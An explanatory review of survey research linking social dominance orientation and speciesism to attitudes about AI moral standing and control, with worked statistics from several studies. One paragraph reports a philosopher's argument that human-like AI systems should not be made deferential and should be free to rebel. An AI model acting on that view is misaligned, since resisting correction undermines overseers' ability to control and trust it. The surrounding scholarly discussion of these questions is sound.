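# Social Dominance, Speciesism and Attitudes to AI Rights and Control: The Survey Evidence

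## The claim and what the surveys measure

Social dominance orientation (SDO) is the degree to which a person prefers a hierarchy in which some social groups dominate others. Psychologists have measured it by questionnaire since the 1990s. High scorers tend to be more prejudiced against immigrants, ethnic minorities, women and the poor, and they also tend to rank humans further above other animals. People build, own, instruct and switch off AI systems, which some philosophers think could one day have feelings. A small group of researchers has begun to study whether the attitudes behind how people rank social groups and animals also shape what they think AI is owed.

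A bolder claim is that wanting to control AI expresses or encourages a domineering attitude towards others. *Beyond the Command* (2021), a feminist study of machine design, argues that it encourages one. One of its examples is a person yelling commands at Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which puts the user in a position of complete power over a device with a woman's voice. It argues that designers who build wholly subservient machines revive the social relations of slavery and colonialism and make them look legitimate. The paper builds on a milder suggestion by the robot ethicist Kate Darling, that people who treat humanlike machines without any ethical standards will learn to treat other people with less empathy. The claim that wanting control expresses a domineering attitude appears more often as a remark about character. An essay in The New Atlantis, *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor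 Worship AI*, counts "the pride of domineering subjugation" as a vice to avoid and treats worship of the machine as its inverse.

Three separate claims hide in this, and they need different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that people who favour domination among humans are also more likely to want AI kept under control. A survey taken at one point in time can test this correlation.

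A stronger claim is that both attitudes have a common root in a single disposition to rank beings. A correlation between the attitudes would fit this claim, but politics, religion or a dislike of new technology could also produce one by pushing both in the same direction. To support a common root, researchers have to show that the correlation remains after controlling for such factors, and preferably that the disposition precedes the attitudes.

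*Beyond the Command* makes the cultivation claim, that practising control over machines makes people more domineering. Only a study that tracks change can test this, either by randomly assigning some people to command a machine or by surveying the same people repeatedly as their use of AI grows. If the habit takes years to form, the claim could be true even if today's surveys showed no correlation. Cultivation could also work through norms of design and language that shift for everyone at once, which a comparison between individuals would miss.

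### Social dominance orientation

The current standard questionnaire comes from *The Nature of Social Dominance Orientation* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2015), which defines social dominance orientation (SDO) as a preference for group-based hierarchy and inequality. Respondents rate statements on a seven-point scale, and researchers average the ratings after reversing the scores for egalitarian statements. A typical item, from an earlier version in *Social Dominance Orientation* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2012), is "Having some groups on top really benefits everybody".

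SDO has two components, dominance and anti-egalitarianism. Dominance is support for some groups openly, even violently, subordinating others. One of its items in the *SDO7 Scale* of Ho and colleagues (2015) is "Some groups of people must be kept in their place". Anti-egalitarianism is opposition to equality between groups, which need not involve force. One of its items is "We should not push for group equality". The two components are correlated but predict different attitudes. Ho and colleagues link dominance to support for persecuting immigrants, old-fashioned racism and a preoccupation with competition between groups, while anti-egalitarianism is more closely related to political conservatism and opposition to welfare and affirmative action. In *French Validation of the Social Dominance Orientation Scale7 (SDO7)*, Ferreira and Nugier (2026) found much the same division among 1,121 people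 who answered a French version.

The division could matter a good deal for attitudes to AI. Someone high on dominance might favor keeping machines subordinate to humans. Someone high on anti-egalitarianism might dislike government intervention in general and so oppose new rules for AI companies. A study that reports one averaged SDO score cannot separate these two tendencies, which could cancel each other out.

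SDO, as Ho and colleagues use the term, is support for hierarchy in general, whichever group is on top. Earlier questionnaires included items that respondents could read as a wish for their own group to win, and the 2015 version removed them. On the new version, African Americans who identified more strongly with their own group scored lower on SDO, as one would expect if the scale measures approval of a hierarchy that puts them at a disadvantage. In any question about humans and AI, though, every respondent belongs to the group on top. A person who wants humans to stay in charge may therefore be expressing loyalty to their own group, which the revised scale is meant to exclude.

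There is still some reason to expect SDO to carry over to machines. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which it predicted feelings about groups that the experimenters had just invented, so it is more than a set of learned prejudices against particular people. They also cite studies that followed the same respondents for up to four years and found that earlier SDO predicted later attitudes and behaviour between groups. These results suggest that SDO is a general disposition, but it is less clear how fixed it is. *Social dominance orientation* (2026), a review in the journal *Political Psychology*, presents evidence that people's scores are stable over time. Ho, Kteily and colleagues (2025), in their own review, *Social dominance orientation*, conclude that genes account for a substantial part of the variation between people, but also that people adapt their level of SDO to their social setting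 and to their group's place in it. SDO could therefore be cultivated in principle, but it is unclear whether giving orders to a chatbot is the right sort of social setting to do so.

SDO differs from right-wing authoritarianism, which is a readiness to submit to established authorities, punish people who break the rules and follow convention. Benjamin David Steele, in a comment on the P2P Foundation's wiki page *Social Dominance Orientation*, writes that authoritarians want everybody to conform to the same norms, whereas people high in SDO want groups kept in their separate places. This is commentary rather than research, but it captures the difference in emphasis. An authoritarian might readily accept an AI system that the proper authorities had approved.

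SDO also differs from bossiness. Every item on the 2015 scale concerns how groups in society should relate to one another, not whether the respondent likes giving orders or interrupts colleagues. A mild-mannered person can believe that some groups belong at the bottom. So if "domineering" describes how someone behaves toward other people, a correlation with SDO is only indirect evidence about it.

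### Moral standing and how surveys measure it

*Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) defines speciesism as "the assignment of different moral worth based on species membership", a definition taken from the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues. Their questionnaire includes an item on whether animals always count for less than humans morally.

Substratism, the parallel bias against machines, means giving an AI less moral weight because it is made of silicon and wires rather than living tissue. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, measured it in a survey of Americans with items such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Substratism*, have since validated an eight-item scale. Someone who scores high on a speciesism or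 substratism questionnaire thinks that animals or machines count for less, but may still object to cruelty.

The moral circle is the boundary around the beings that a person thinks deserve moral consideration. To map it, researchers give people a list and ask, "In which circle of moral concern would you put the following entities?" Pauketat and Anthis used twelve entities, including a charity worker and robots, and scored each from 3 for the inner circle to 0 for outside the boundary. The total measures the overall breadth of a person's concern, so someone could score high by including animals and strangers while leaving robots out. For a more specific measure, of moral exclusion, researchers ask whether people agree with the statement "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too" and count disagreement as exclusion.

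Mind perception is how far a person attributes thought and feeling to another being. Respondents rate from 0 to 100 how capable an AI is of, for example, "thinking analytically" or "having feelings". Psychologists separate agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel, because they support different moral roles. Agency makes a being a moral agent, which can do right or wrong, and experience makes it a moral patient, which others can treat rightly or wrongly. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people credited AI systems with moderate agency and very little experience. Someone may therefore refuse AI moral concern because they believe it feels nothing. This belief is a factual judgement, possibly correct about current systems, and need not involve a preference for hierarchy.

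Even support for protecting AI is ambiguous. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 academic works and found that some writers favour moral consideration for the machines' own sake and others for its effects on human society. A respondent who agrees that nobody should inflict cruel treatment on robots may believe that robots can suffer, or may accept the cultivation claim and worry that cruelty harms the person who practises it.

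### Three meanings of control

"Control" in this debate can mean three things. Operational control means monitoring a running system, correcting it, restricting what it can reach and shutting it down. Limits on creation are bans or slowdowns on building certain systems, such as sentient ones or ones smarter than humans. Regulation of developers places legal duties on companies, such as testing a product or paying for the damage it causes. Only operational control involves power over an existing AI system, because a ban on sentient AI would prevent such systems from being built and liability law restricts companies.

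Supporting any of these kinds of control is different from denying AI moral standing. An invented respondent, Marta, gives 1 out of 7 to the statement that having some groups on top benefits everybody, 2 to the statement that artificial beings always count for less than humans, and 6 to the one about fairness. She also wants engineers to monitor every powerful AI system and be able to switch it off, because nobody can yet tell reliably which systems are dangerous. She would ban sentient AI for now, since a company could make a million copies of a suffering mind and neglect them all. And she wants developers to pay for the harm they cause. Marta scores at the top on each kind of control and near the bottom on SDO and substratism, and her answers are consistent.

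Real people argue along similar lines. In *Control, Cooperation and AI Welfare* (2025), a talk at a conference on AI control, Kathleen Finlinson argued for combining control with cooperation and concern for the systems' well-being. Finlinson co-founded Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies AI consciousness and welfare. A forum post, *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, relays an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems themselves. *Robot Rights?* (2020) takes the opposite combination of views, arguing against granting robots rights while also rejecting the idea of the robot as a slave. Its concern is with powerful people who use AI to oppress others.

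In *Against Safety and Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that designers should not make AI systems with human-like capacities safe and deferential. He calls a system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and he thinks systems with human-like capacities must have the liberty to rebel. If he is right, concern for those systems counts against some forms of control. This complicates the survey evidence, because respondents who share his view would oppose control and support AI rights on principle, and the resulting correlation would not show whether people who disagree with them are domineering.

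A survey by Pauketat and Anthis unintentionally tested whether protecting people from AI is the opposite of supporting AI. They asked 283 people about joining campaigns for AI rights and about signing a petition to protect people against harmful behaviour by AI. They planned to reverse the scores on the protective items and add them to the scale, but the reversed items correlated negatively with the rest. People who were more willing to campaign for AI also tended to be more willing to campaign for protection from it. Pauketat and Anthis dropped the items and suggest that the mixed wording may have confused respondents. Some people may also be inclined to sign petitions whatever the cause. Either way, researchers cannot treat a wish for protection as a measure of hostility to AI rights.

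### Reading r and β

Most of the evidence is reported as one of two numbers. One is the correlation coefficient, r, which shows how closely two measures go together. It ranges from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). Its square is the share of variance the two measures have in common.

Suppose a survey found a correlation of r = −0.30 between SDO and support for AI rights. The square of r is 0.09, so the two measures would share 9 percent of their variance. Many people with high SDO would still support AI rights, and many with low SDO would oppose them. Even if the true correlation were zero, about one in twenty surveys of 283 people would find an r above 0.12 or below −0.12 purely by chance.

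The standardised coefficient, β, answers a narrower question: how far the outcome differs, in standard deviations, between people one standard deviation apart on a predictor who are alike on the other predictors. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average.) Say the same survey also measured conservatism, which correlates at 0.50 with SDO and at −0.40 with support for AI rights. With two predictors, the coefficient for SDO is

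β = (−0.30 − (−0.40 × 0.50)) / (1 − 0.50²) = −0.10 / 0.75 ≈ −0.13.

Among people with equally conservative views, those who score one standard deviation higher on SDO would on average support AI rights 0.13 standard deviations less. If a standard deviation of support is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, that is about a fifth of a point. Holding conservatism constant removes more than half of the original relation, because conservatism is correlated with both SDO and support for AI rights. But if a preference for hierarchy is part of what makes people conservative, this also removes some of the influence the researcher wanted to measure, so the smaller number is not necessarily more accurate.

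## Dominance orientation and attitudes to animals

The expectation that SDO will predict attitudes to AI comes from research showing that it predicts attitudes to animals, even though the SDO questionnaire mentions neither animals nor machines. Whether SDO should also predict attitudes to AI depends on why it is correlated with attitudes to animals, which psychologists still dispute.

### The model and its central test

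*Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice* (Dhont, Hodson and Leite, 2016) proposed the social dominance human-animal relations model (SD-HARM) to explain why people who are prejudiced against ethnic minorities tend to be more speciesist too. According to the model, both attitudes depend on social dominance orientation (SDO), so they can be correlated without either causing the other. On this account, someone who thinks that some groups belong on top will apply this belief to ethnic groups and also to animals, which Dhont and colleagues call "perhaps the quintessential low-status outgroup".

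If the model is right, prejudice and speciesism should be almost uncorrelated among people with the same SDO score. The psychologist Jim Sidanius and his colleagues had already used this reasoning in the 1990s to study racism and political conservatism, and found that the correlation between the two largely disappeared once they held SDO constant.

The first figures for animals came from 191 Canadian undergraduates, whom Dhont, Hodson and two other psychologists surveyed for a paper in 2014. Ethnic prejudice correlated with speciesism at 0.34. SDO correlated with prejudice at 0.45 and with speciesism at 0.56. If SDO were the only connection between prejudice and speciesism, those two would correlate at 0.45 × 0.56, or about 0.25. A partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains when a third measure is constant, takes the excess over that figure and rescales it to allow for the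 variance that SDO accounts for in each attitude:

(0.34 − 0.45 × 0.56) / √((1 − 0.45²) × (1 − 0.56²)) = 0.088 / 0.740 ≈ 0.12.

Prejudice and speciesism shared about 12 percent of their variance among the students before adjustment for social dominance orientation (SDO), and a little over 1 percent after it. If the true correlation after adjustment were zero, a sample of 191 would still show one at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in ten.

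In 2016 Dhont and colleagues repeated the test on 118 Belgian psychology students, 198 people in the UK (mostly psychology students, with some of their parents) and 573 white Americans recruited online. Respondents rated 12 or 13 statements about practices such as hunting, fur farming and animal testing. Speciesism in these studies therefore means support for using animals for human benefit, which is close but not identical to the definition in terms of moral weight.

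| Sample | People | SDO and prejudice | SDO and speciesism | Prejudice and speciesism | Prejudice and speciesism, SDO held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (2014) | 191 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Belgium | 118 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| UK | 198 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.19 | −0.003 |
| US | 573 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Combined | 1,080 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The correlation between prejudice and speciesism shrank in every sample. The combined correlation was 0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.116. This interval only just includes zero, so a small direct link may well exist. The relation between SDO and speciesism is much firmer, but the two share only 18 percent of their variance, and Dhont and colleagues conclude that SDO alone is not sufficient to explain speciesism.

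They also held each of the other two variables constant in turn. With ethnic prejudice held constant, SDO still correlated with speciesism at 0.28 in Belgium, 0.32 in the UK and 0.35 in the US. With speciesism held constant, SDO still correlated with prejudice at 0.38 or more in all three countries. Only SDO could account for the correlation between the other two. This result follows from the model, but the test somewhat favours SDO because the correlation between prejudice and speciesism was the smallest of the three in every sample, and so the easiest to account for.

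The results also help answer an old objection to SDO research. Some psychologists argue that SDO scores have no fixed meaning, because people fill in the questionnaire with a particular group in mind and their scores reflect only how they feel about that group. Dhont and colleagues reply that SDO also predicts attitudes to animals, and few people can have had whales or rabbits in mind while rating statements about inequality between groups of people.

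### Measuring speciesism separately

The questionnaires in these early studies mixed moral views with factual ones. The British and American surveys, for example, included the statement "Much of scientific research done with animals is unnecessary and cruel." A respondent who thinks the research is necessary but still wrong has no good way to answer. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, set out to build a scale without this fault. They wrote 27 candidate statements, revised them with advice from the philosophers Peter Singer and Oscar Horta and the legal scholar Steven Wise, among others, and tested them on 1,108 Americans. They kept six for the Speciesism Scale, including "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to" and a reverse-scored statement that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights.

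Scores on the new scale are stable, at least over four weeks. Caviola and colleagues gave it to 333 people twice, that far apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88, which is too high to be explained by passing moods.

They then gave the scale to another 242 Americans, along with measures of several prejudices. Speciesism correlated with SDO at 0.42, almost exactly the figure Dhont and colleagues had found with a different questionnaire. With SDO held constant, speciesism's correlation with racism fell from 0.32 to 0.01, and its correlation with homophobia fell from 0.17 to 0.04. Its correlation with sexism fell from 0.41 to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. SDO therefore seems to explain the whole link between speciesism and racism in this sample, but only about half of the link with sexism.

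Empathy complicates the model more. People who reported more concern for others in distress were less speciesist (r = −0.46). This correlation is slightly stronger than the one with SDO, and holding SDO constant reduced it only to −0.31. Caviola and colleagues conclude that empathic concern is an independent route to rejecting speciesism. A person could therefore score low on speciesism because they dislike hierarchy, because they feel for animals, or for both reasons.

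SDO was a much worse predictor when the outcome was a decision. In one study, 140 people divided 100 points between pairs of charities, knowing that the researchers would split a real donation accordingly. On average, they gave 68 points to a charity for humans when the alternative was one for animals, 72 to one for humans with severe mental disabilities when the alternative was one for chimpanzees, and 69 to one for dogs when the alternative was one for pigs. Scores on the Speciesism Scale predicted all three divisions, even after Caviola and colleagues controlled for SDO, empathy and beliefs about each kind of being's intelligence and capacity to suffer. SDO was not a statistically significant predictor of any of them.

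The participants rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than the disabled humans (67 to 54 on a scale of 100) and at least as capable of suffering, yet gave the chimpanzees much less. So beliefs about minds do not fully explain how people rank other beings, though they explain some of it, since the more speciesist participants also thought animals less intelligent and less able to suffer. Caviola and colleagues did not test whether these beliefs lead to speciesism or result from it.

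In the last study, 99 students at a British university chose which of two organisations to help by commenting on its campaign material: one that seeks legal rights for chimpanzees, or one that runs homeless shelters. Those who chose the chimpanzees scored lower on speciesism, as expected, but higher on SDO (2.72 against 2.14 on a seven-point scale). Caviola and colleagues give the SDO difference little weight, because most of the students had very low SDO scores and the difference did not appear in an online pilot with 51 people. The result is still plausible, because homeless people are a low-status group and someone who favours hierarchy may prefer helping a chimpanzee to helping them. Studies of AI could easily have the same problem if they make respondents choose between machines and disadvantaged people.

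### Politics and general hostility

Conservatives tend to score higher on both SDO and speciesism, so politics might explain the correlation entirely. To test this, Dhont and colleagues asked their American participants to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, and also measured right-wing authoritarianism. With both held constant, the coefficient linking SDO to speciesism fell from 0.40 to about 0.29, so political allegiance does not fully explain the correlation. Conservatism also predicted speciesism independently of SDO, with a coefficient of about the same size. Dhont and colleagues suggest that people see animal rights as a left-wing cause and support or oppose it according to their own politics.

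Politics was less closely related to speciesism among the Americans whom Caviola and colleagues surveyed. Conservatism correlated with speciesism at only 0.25, and this dropped to 0.07 with SDO held constant. In both studies, SDO predicted speciesism even after controlling for politics, but the results differ on whether politics still predicts speciesism after controlling for SDO.

Authoritarianism had no significant relation to speciesism in any of the three 2016 samples once Dhont and colleagues controlled for SDO. It did, however, predict agreement with statements such as "The rise of vegetarianism poses a threat to our country's cultural customs". Authoritarians seem to react to people who challenge a tradition of eating meat, whereas people high in SDO are more willing to put humans above animals.

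Most of these samples consisted of students or online volunteers. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (Jaeger, 2023) used much larger surveys of the general public. The first, from 2008, covered 56,759 people in 46 European countries. Interviewers showed them a list of groups and asked which they would not like to have as neighbours. They also asked whether "Humans were meant to rule over nature". People who objected to neighbours of another race agreed with this more, by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, or 0.09 points after Jaeger controlled for sex, age, education, income, religion and political orientation. The difference is real but very small, and the question was about nature in general rather than animals.

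In Jaeger's European data, the belief that humans should rule over nature went with objecting to marginalised groups, such as immigrants and gay people, but not with objecting to groups that are not usually marginalised, such as Christians and large families. This is evidence against the idea that some people are simply hostile to everyone, human or animal. SD-HARM predicts this difference, because SDO is about keeping low-status groups low.

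Jaeger's second study combined 1,566 Dutch adults' answers to a 2012 survey about meat with their views on immigrants from a separate survey. People more prejudiced against immigrants had a more favourable view of meat from conventional farms (r = 0.22), said they ate meat more often (r = 0.12) and were less willing to replace it with a substitute once a week (r = −0.22). These relationships remained significant with similar controls, but prejudice no longer predicted guilt about meat production or the view that it was morally acceptable.

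Neither study measured SDO, so Jaeger could confirm only the model's starting point, that prejudice against people and attitudes to animals are correlated. He also cites a 2019 study by L. M. Jackson in which the link between speciesism and prejudice remained when SDO was held constant. Together with the result for sexism, this suggests that the two attitudes have other shared sources besides SDO.

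### Similar questions, similar answers

Part of the correlation between SDO and speciesism may come from the wording of the questionnaires. The SDO scale that Caviola and colleagues used includes the item "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups", and their Speciesism Scale includes "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". Both items bluntly rank one category below another. A respondent who is comfortable with blunt ranking, or who is less worried about how the answers look, will tend to agree with both.

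Dhont and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 with social dominance orientation, even though most of their statements about animals concerned particular practices, such as killing animals for their fur, and did not rank anyone. This is only a partial answer, because respondents were still rating their agreement with general statements on a seven-point scale.

Two Polish surveys avoided this by asking people to judge specific acts. In the first, interviewers visited a representative sample of 400 adults at home and described four scenes in which humans harm animals. People with higher SDO scores condemned the acts less, with a correlation of −0.22. In the second, 324 members of an online panel judged 13 scenes, and the correlation was −0.29. Authoritarianism did not reduce condemnation in either survey.

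These correlations are weaker than the usual 0.4, as one would expect if similar wording had inflated the earlier figures. They may also be weaker because the average rating in the second survey was 4.78 out of 5, where 5 meant extremely wrong, which left little disagreement for SDO to predict. The high average also means that people with high SDO scores were rarely indifferent to cruelty.

*The roots of ecological dominance orientation* (2022) introduces a scale for ecological dominance orientation, a preference for a world organised as a hierarchy with humans at the top. The scale draws on a popular image that contrasts a human-centred arrangement of people, animals and nature with one centred on the ecosystem. In five studies with 2,407 people in two countries, scores were reliable over time and predicted environmentally friendly behaviour. They also predicted speciesism, modern sexism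 and dehumanisation beyond established measures of personal ideology.

A preference about humans and nature also predicted sexism, which broadly supports the idea of a general disposition to rank both people and species. The finding fits less well with the view that SDO underlies all of these attitudes. If how people place humans in nature predicts speciesism beyond standard measures of ideology, then some speciesism comes from beliefs about humanity's place in the world. Such beliefs could matter for attitudes to AI too, although the image concerns the natural world, where a computer has no obvious position.

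### Which comes first

None of the coefficients above linking SDO or prejudice to attitudes to animals come from tracking changes in the same people's attitudes. Jaeger's Dutch data come from two surveys at different times, but include only one measurement of each attitude. The partial correlations cannot show that SDO came first either. If resentment of a minority led people to approve of hierarchy, and that approval then made them more speciesist, holding SDO constant would shrink the link between prejudice and speciesism by exactly as much as if SDO caused both. Dhont and colleagues acknowledge that their test is statistically equivalent to a test for such a chain. They prefer SDO as the starting point because of social dominance theory and evidence that SDO is a fairly stable trait.

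Hodson and the psychologist Kimberly Costello have proposed that attitudes to animals influence attitudes to people. In their interspecies model of prejudice, a belief in a deep divide between humans and animals makes it possible to degrade a group by likening its members to animals. In a 2010 experiment, they found that stressing how similar animals are to humans reduced prejudice against immigrants, among people both low and high in SDO. So attitudes to animals can change attitudes to people, which a pure common-root model does not require. Both models can be partly right. Speciesism cannot fully explain the link between SDO and prejudice, because the two still correlated in the 2016 samples after the researchers held speciesism constant.

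Dhont and colleagues raise a further possibility that matters more for AI. People high in SDO may oppose a higher status for animals because it would make it harder to look down on people whom others compare to animals, rather than because they want to dominate animals. Speciesism would then be a side effect of wanting to preserve the hierarchy among human groups. A study of environmental attitudes by Taciano Milfont and Chris Sibley makes this somewhat more plausible. They found that SDO predicted support for a new mine when only high-status groups would benefit, but not when low-status groups would benefit as well. To test the idea for animals, researchers would have to compare people's reactions to raising the status of animals when this does and does not affect the standing of human groups. Dhont and colleagues recommended such an experiment but did not run one.

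### The prediction for AI

Extending SD-HARM to AI requires one extra assumption, that people see AI systems as a low-status group. If they do, social dominance theory implies that SDO should apply to AI, because SDO is support for group dominance "regardless of the manner in which these groups are defined". People who score high on SDO should then also score high on substratism. Researchers have since measured this correlation directly. Speciesism and substratism should also correlate, and that correlation should weaken when SDO is held constant.

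In the animal studies, SDO correlates with speciesism at 0.43. If it correlated as strongly with substratism, and nothing else connected the two biases, speciesism and substratism would correlate with each other at 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.18. A much higher correlation would mean that people who devalue both animals and machines have some reason besides SDO, such as low empathy, religious belief or doubt about non-human minds.

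If speciesism is only a side effect of attitudes to human groups, SDO should be a weaker predictor of opposition to AI rights. Racists have long compared people to animals, but far fewer insults compare a low-status group to software. Granting a chatbot moral standing would do little to raise the standing of immigrants, so people high in SDO would have less reason to object to it.

AI also differs from animals in that many people see it as a threat to their jobs or safety, which could disturb the pattern. Dhont and colleagues point out that animals play a passive part in their relations with humans and are unlikely to be seen as a political or economic threat. People who fear AI might want to restrict it whatever their views on hierarchy.

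The model suggests that people high in SDO will favour one of the three kinds of control, operational control, if they think of it as keeping a subordinate in its place. It gives no clear reason to expect them to want the other two, limits on creation and regulation of developers. Dhont and colleagues cite research in which people high in SDO were more supportive of exploiting natural resources. By analogy, people high in SDO might want companies to build more AI systems and face fewer legal duties.

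## A direct test: dominance orientation and moral concern for AI

If people rank machines for the same reason that they rank animals, those with a high social dominance orientation (SDO) should also be more substratist and more willing to leave AI outside the moral circle. Pauketat and Anthis tested this prediction in 2021, having publicly registered in advance their hypothesis that SDO would lower moral concern for AI. SDO was one of their weaker predictors.

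### The survey

Pauketat and Anthis recruited 300 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded 17 who failed an attention check. The remaining 283 were 34 years old on average, 60 percent female and 68 percent white. They leaned liberal, averaging 2.96 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). About 39 percent owned a robot or AI device, but the average participant interacted with such devices, or read or watched things about them, only a few times a year.

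Respondents first received a definition of "artificial beings" that covered robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains, including ones that do not exist yet. They then answered questions on sixteen possible predictors of moral concern. Some do not concern machines, such as SDO, openness to new experiences and a sense of being a citizen of the world. Others concern machines directly, such as substratism, feelings of threat from robots, and emotions towards AI ranging from admiration to disgust. Science-fiction fan identity is how much being a fan matters to someone, with items such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan". Techno-animism is the belief that technological objects have something like a soul or a life force. One of its items describes the boundaries between humanity, nature and technology as "vague and interchangeable".

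Pauketat and Anthis measured moral concern in nine ways. They asked respondents how much thought and feeling AI has now and will have in the future, and whether AI's feelings, now and in the future, are worth as much as human ones. They also measured the breadth of each person's moral circle, moral exclusion of AI, willingness to campaign for AI rights and support for six pro-AI policies, and they let respondents give any part of a $2 bonus to charity. None of the nine measures covers monitoring AI, banning it or regulating the companies that make it, so the study is evidence about attitudes to AI's moral standing but not about these three kinds of control.

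The 2021 study's average answers are out of date because it was conducted before ChatGPT existed. Respondents gave the minds of current AI systems 36 points out of 100 and those of future systems 55. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) published a newer survey of what the public thinks about AI. The 2021 study remains useful for showing how attitudes relate to one another, because those relationships may change more slowly than the averages.

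For each outcome, Pauketat and Anthis ran a regression in six steps and added a new group of predictors at each:

1. demographics, including politics, religion, diet and contact with AI
2. thinking about the future and thinking abstractly
3. SDO and science-fiction fan identity
4. broad beliefs and norms, including techno-animism and global citizenship
5. attitudes to technology, including substratism
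6. emotions towards AI

They added general traits to the model before specific attitudes because they assumed that the attitudes grow out of the traits. The coefficient they report for each predictor comes from the step where they added it, so it is adjusted for the other predictors in that step and earlier ones, but not for any added later.

Pauketat and Anthis entered SDO two steps before substratism, so the SDO coefficient includes any influence that runs through substratism. If people high in SDO deny AI fair treatment because they are substratist, entering substratism first would have attributed that effect to substratism and made SDO look irrelevant.

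### SDO beside the other predictors

Pauketat and Anthis give full results for three outcomes, which they chose to represent three broad kinds of moral concern. The table below shows standardised coefficients (β), with asterisks marking those that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. A positive coefficient means less concern for AI when the outcome is moral exclusion, but a wider moral circle or more mind attributed to future AI for the other two outcomes.

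| Predictor | Step | Moral exclusion of AI | Breadth of moral circle | Mind of future AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | 1 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| SDO | 3 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Science-fiction fan identity | 3 | −0.36* | 0.07 | 0.30* |
| Techno-animism | 4 | −0.38* | 0.02 | 0.28* |
| Global citizenship | 4 | −0.16 | 0.23* | 0.16 |
| Substratism | 5 | 0.48* | −0.18 | −0.30* |
| Positive emotions | 6 | −0.29* | 0.08 | 0.19* |

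SDO is most fairly compared with science-fiction fan identity, because both were added to the regression at the same step, with the same controls. Moral exclusion, measured from 1 to 7, was just 0.03 points higher for each additional point on the seven-point SDO scale, but 0.38 points lower for each additional point of science-fiction fan identity. Adding the two predictors raised the share of variance explained from 13 to 24 percent, and fan identity must account for nearly all of that gain.

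It is unclear why science fiction matters. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that stories might persuade readers or accustom them to seeing things from a robot's point of view. It is equally possible that people who already sympathise with robots enjoy stories about them.

SDO is unlikely to predict the more political outcomes much better. Moral exclusion correlated at −0.80 with willingness to campaign for AI rights and at −0.81 with support for pro-AI policies, so all three seem to measure much the same attitude. In their discussion, Pauketat and Anthis list SDO among the predictors that had less impact than they expected.

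A coefficient near zero is still compatible with a small effect. In standardised units, the 95 percent confidence interval for SDO runs from about −0.12 to 0.17 for moral exclusion, and from −0.25 to 0.04 for the mind of future AI. The study can therefore rule out an effect on moral exclusion as large as that of science fiction, but not a modest one. If SDO influenced moral exclusion only by making people more substratist, the expected coefficient would be roughly 0.08, the product of the correlation between SDO and substratism (0.16) and the link between substratism and moral exclusion (0.48). This is well inside the interval, so the data fit a weak indirect effect about as well as no effect.

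### How much a correlation of 0.16 means

The correlation between SDO and substratism is the most direct test of the prediction from the animal research. It was positive, as predicted, but only 0.16, so the two measures share 2.6 percent of their variance. With 283 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.27.

Pauketat and Anthis report a p-value of 0.022 for this correlation. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if the true one is zero. For r = 0.16 and 283 people, the usual calculation gives about 0.007, and rounding cannot account for the difference. The most likely explanation is that they corrected for multiple tests. Researchers who run many tests will get some low p-values by luck, and Pauketat and Anthis used a standard method, the false discovery rate, that raises p-values to allow for this. This correction would turn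 0.007 into 0.022 if roughly a third of the correlations tested together were at least as strong as this one. They do not say whether they corrected this p-value, but the correlation is statistically significant either way.

Imperfect questionnaires also make correlations look weaker than they are, an effect known as attenuation. Some of the variation in any score is noise from careless reading or odd interpretations of an item, and noise in one scale does not go with noise in another. Researchers estimate a scale's reliability from how consistently people answer its items. Here it was 0.84 for the four SDO items and 0.89 for the six on substratism, where 1 would mean no noise. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

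0.16 / √(0.84 × 0.89) = 0.16 / 0.865 ≈ 0.19.

Even with perfect questionnaires, then, SDO and substratism would share less than 4 percent of their variance.

For comparison, SDO correlated with speciesism at 0.42 in the American sample of Caviola and colleagues. If the true correlations were equal, samples of these sizes would differ this much only about one time in a thousand. Some of the gap may be due to the studies using different samples and different sets of SDO items.

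The difference also bears on whether similar wording inflates the correlation between SDO and speciesism. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) adapted the substratism questionnaire from the Speciesism Scale, and the statements in both are equally blunt. If this blunt wording were the main reason SDO correlates with speciesism, SDO should correlate about as strongly with substratism, but it does not. This is some evidence that the link between SDO and attitudes to animals is more than an effect of wording.

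Pauketat and Anthis suggest that SDO and prejudice against non-biological minds may be psychologically separate. One possible reason is that people see AI as a product rather than as a group with a place in the social order. Another is that speciesism mainly protects the hierarchy among humans, as Dhont and colleagues suggested it might, and AI has little bearing on that hierarchy. Pauketat and Anthis did not ask whether respondents saw AI as a group or what status they thought it had, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

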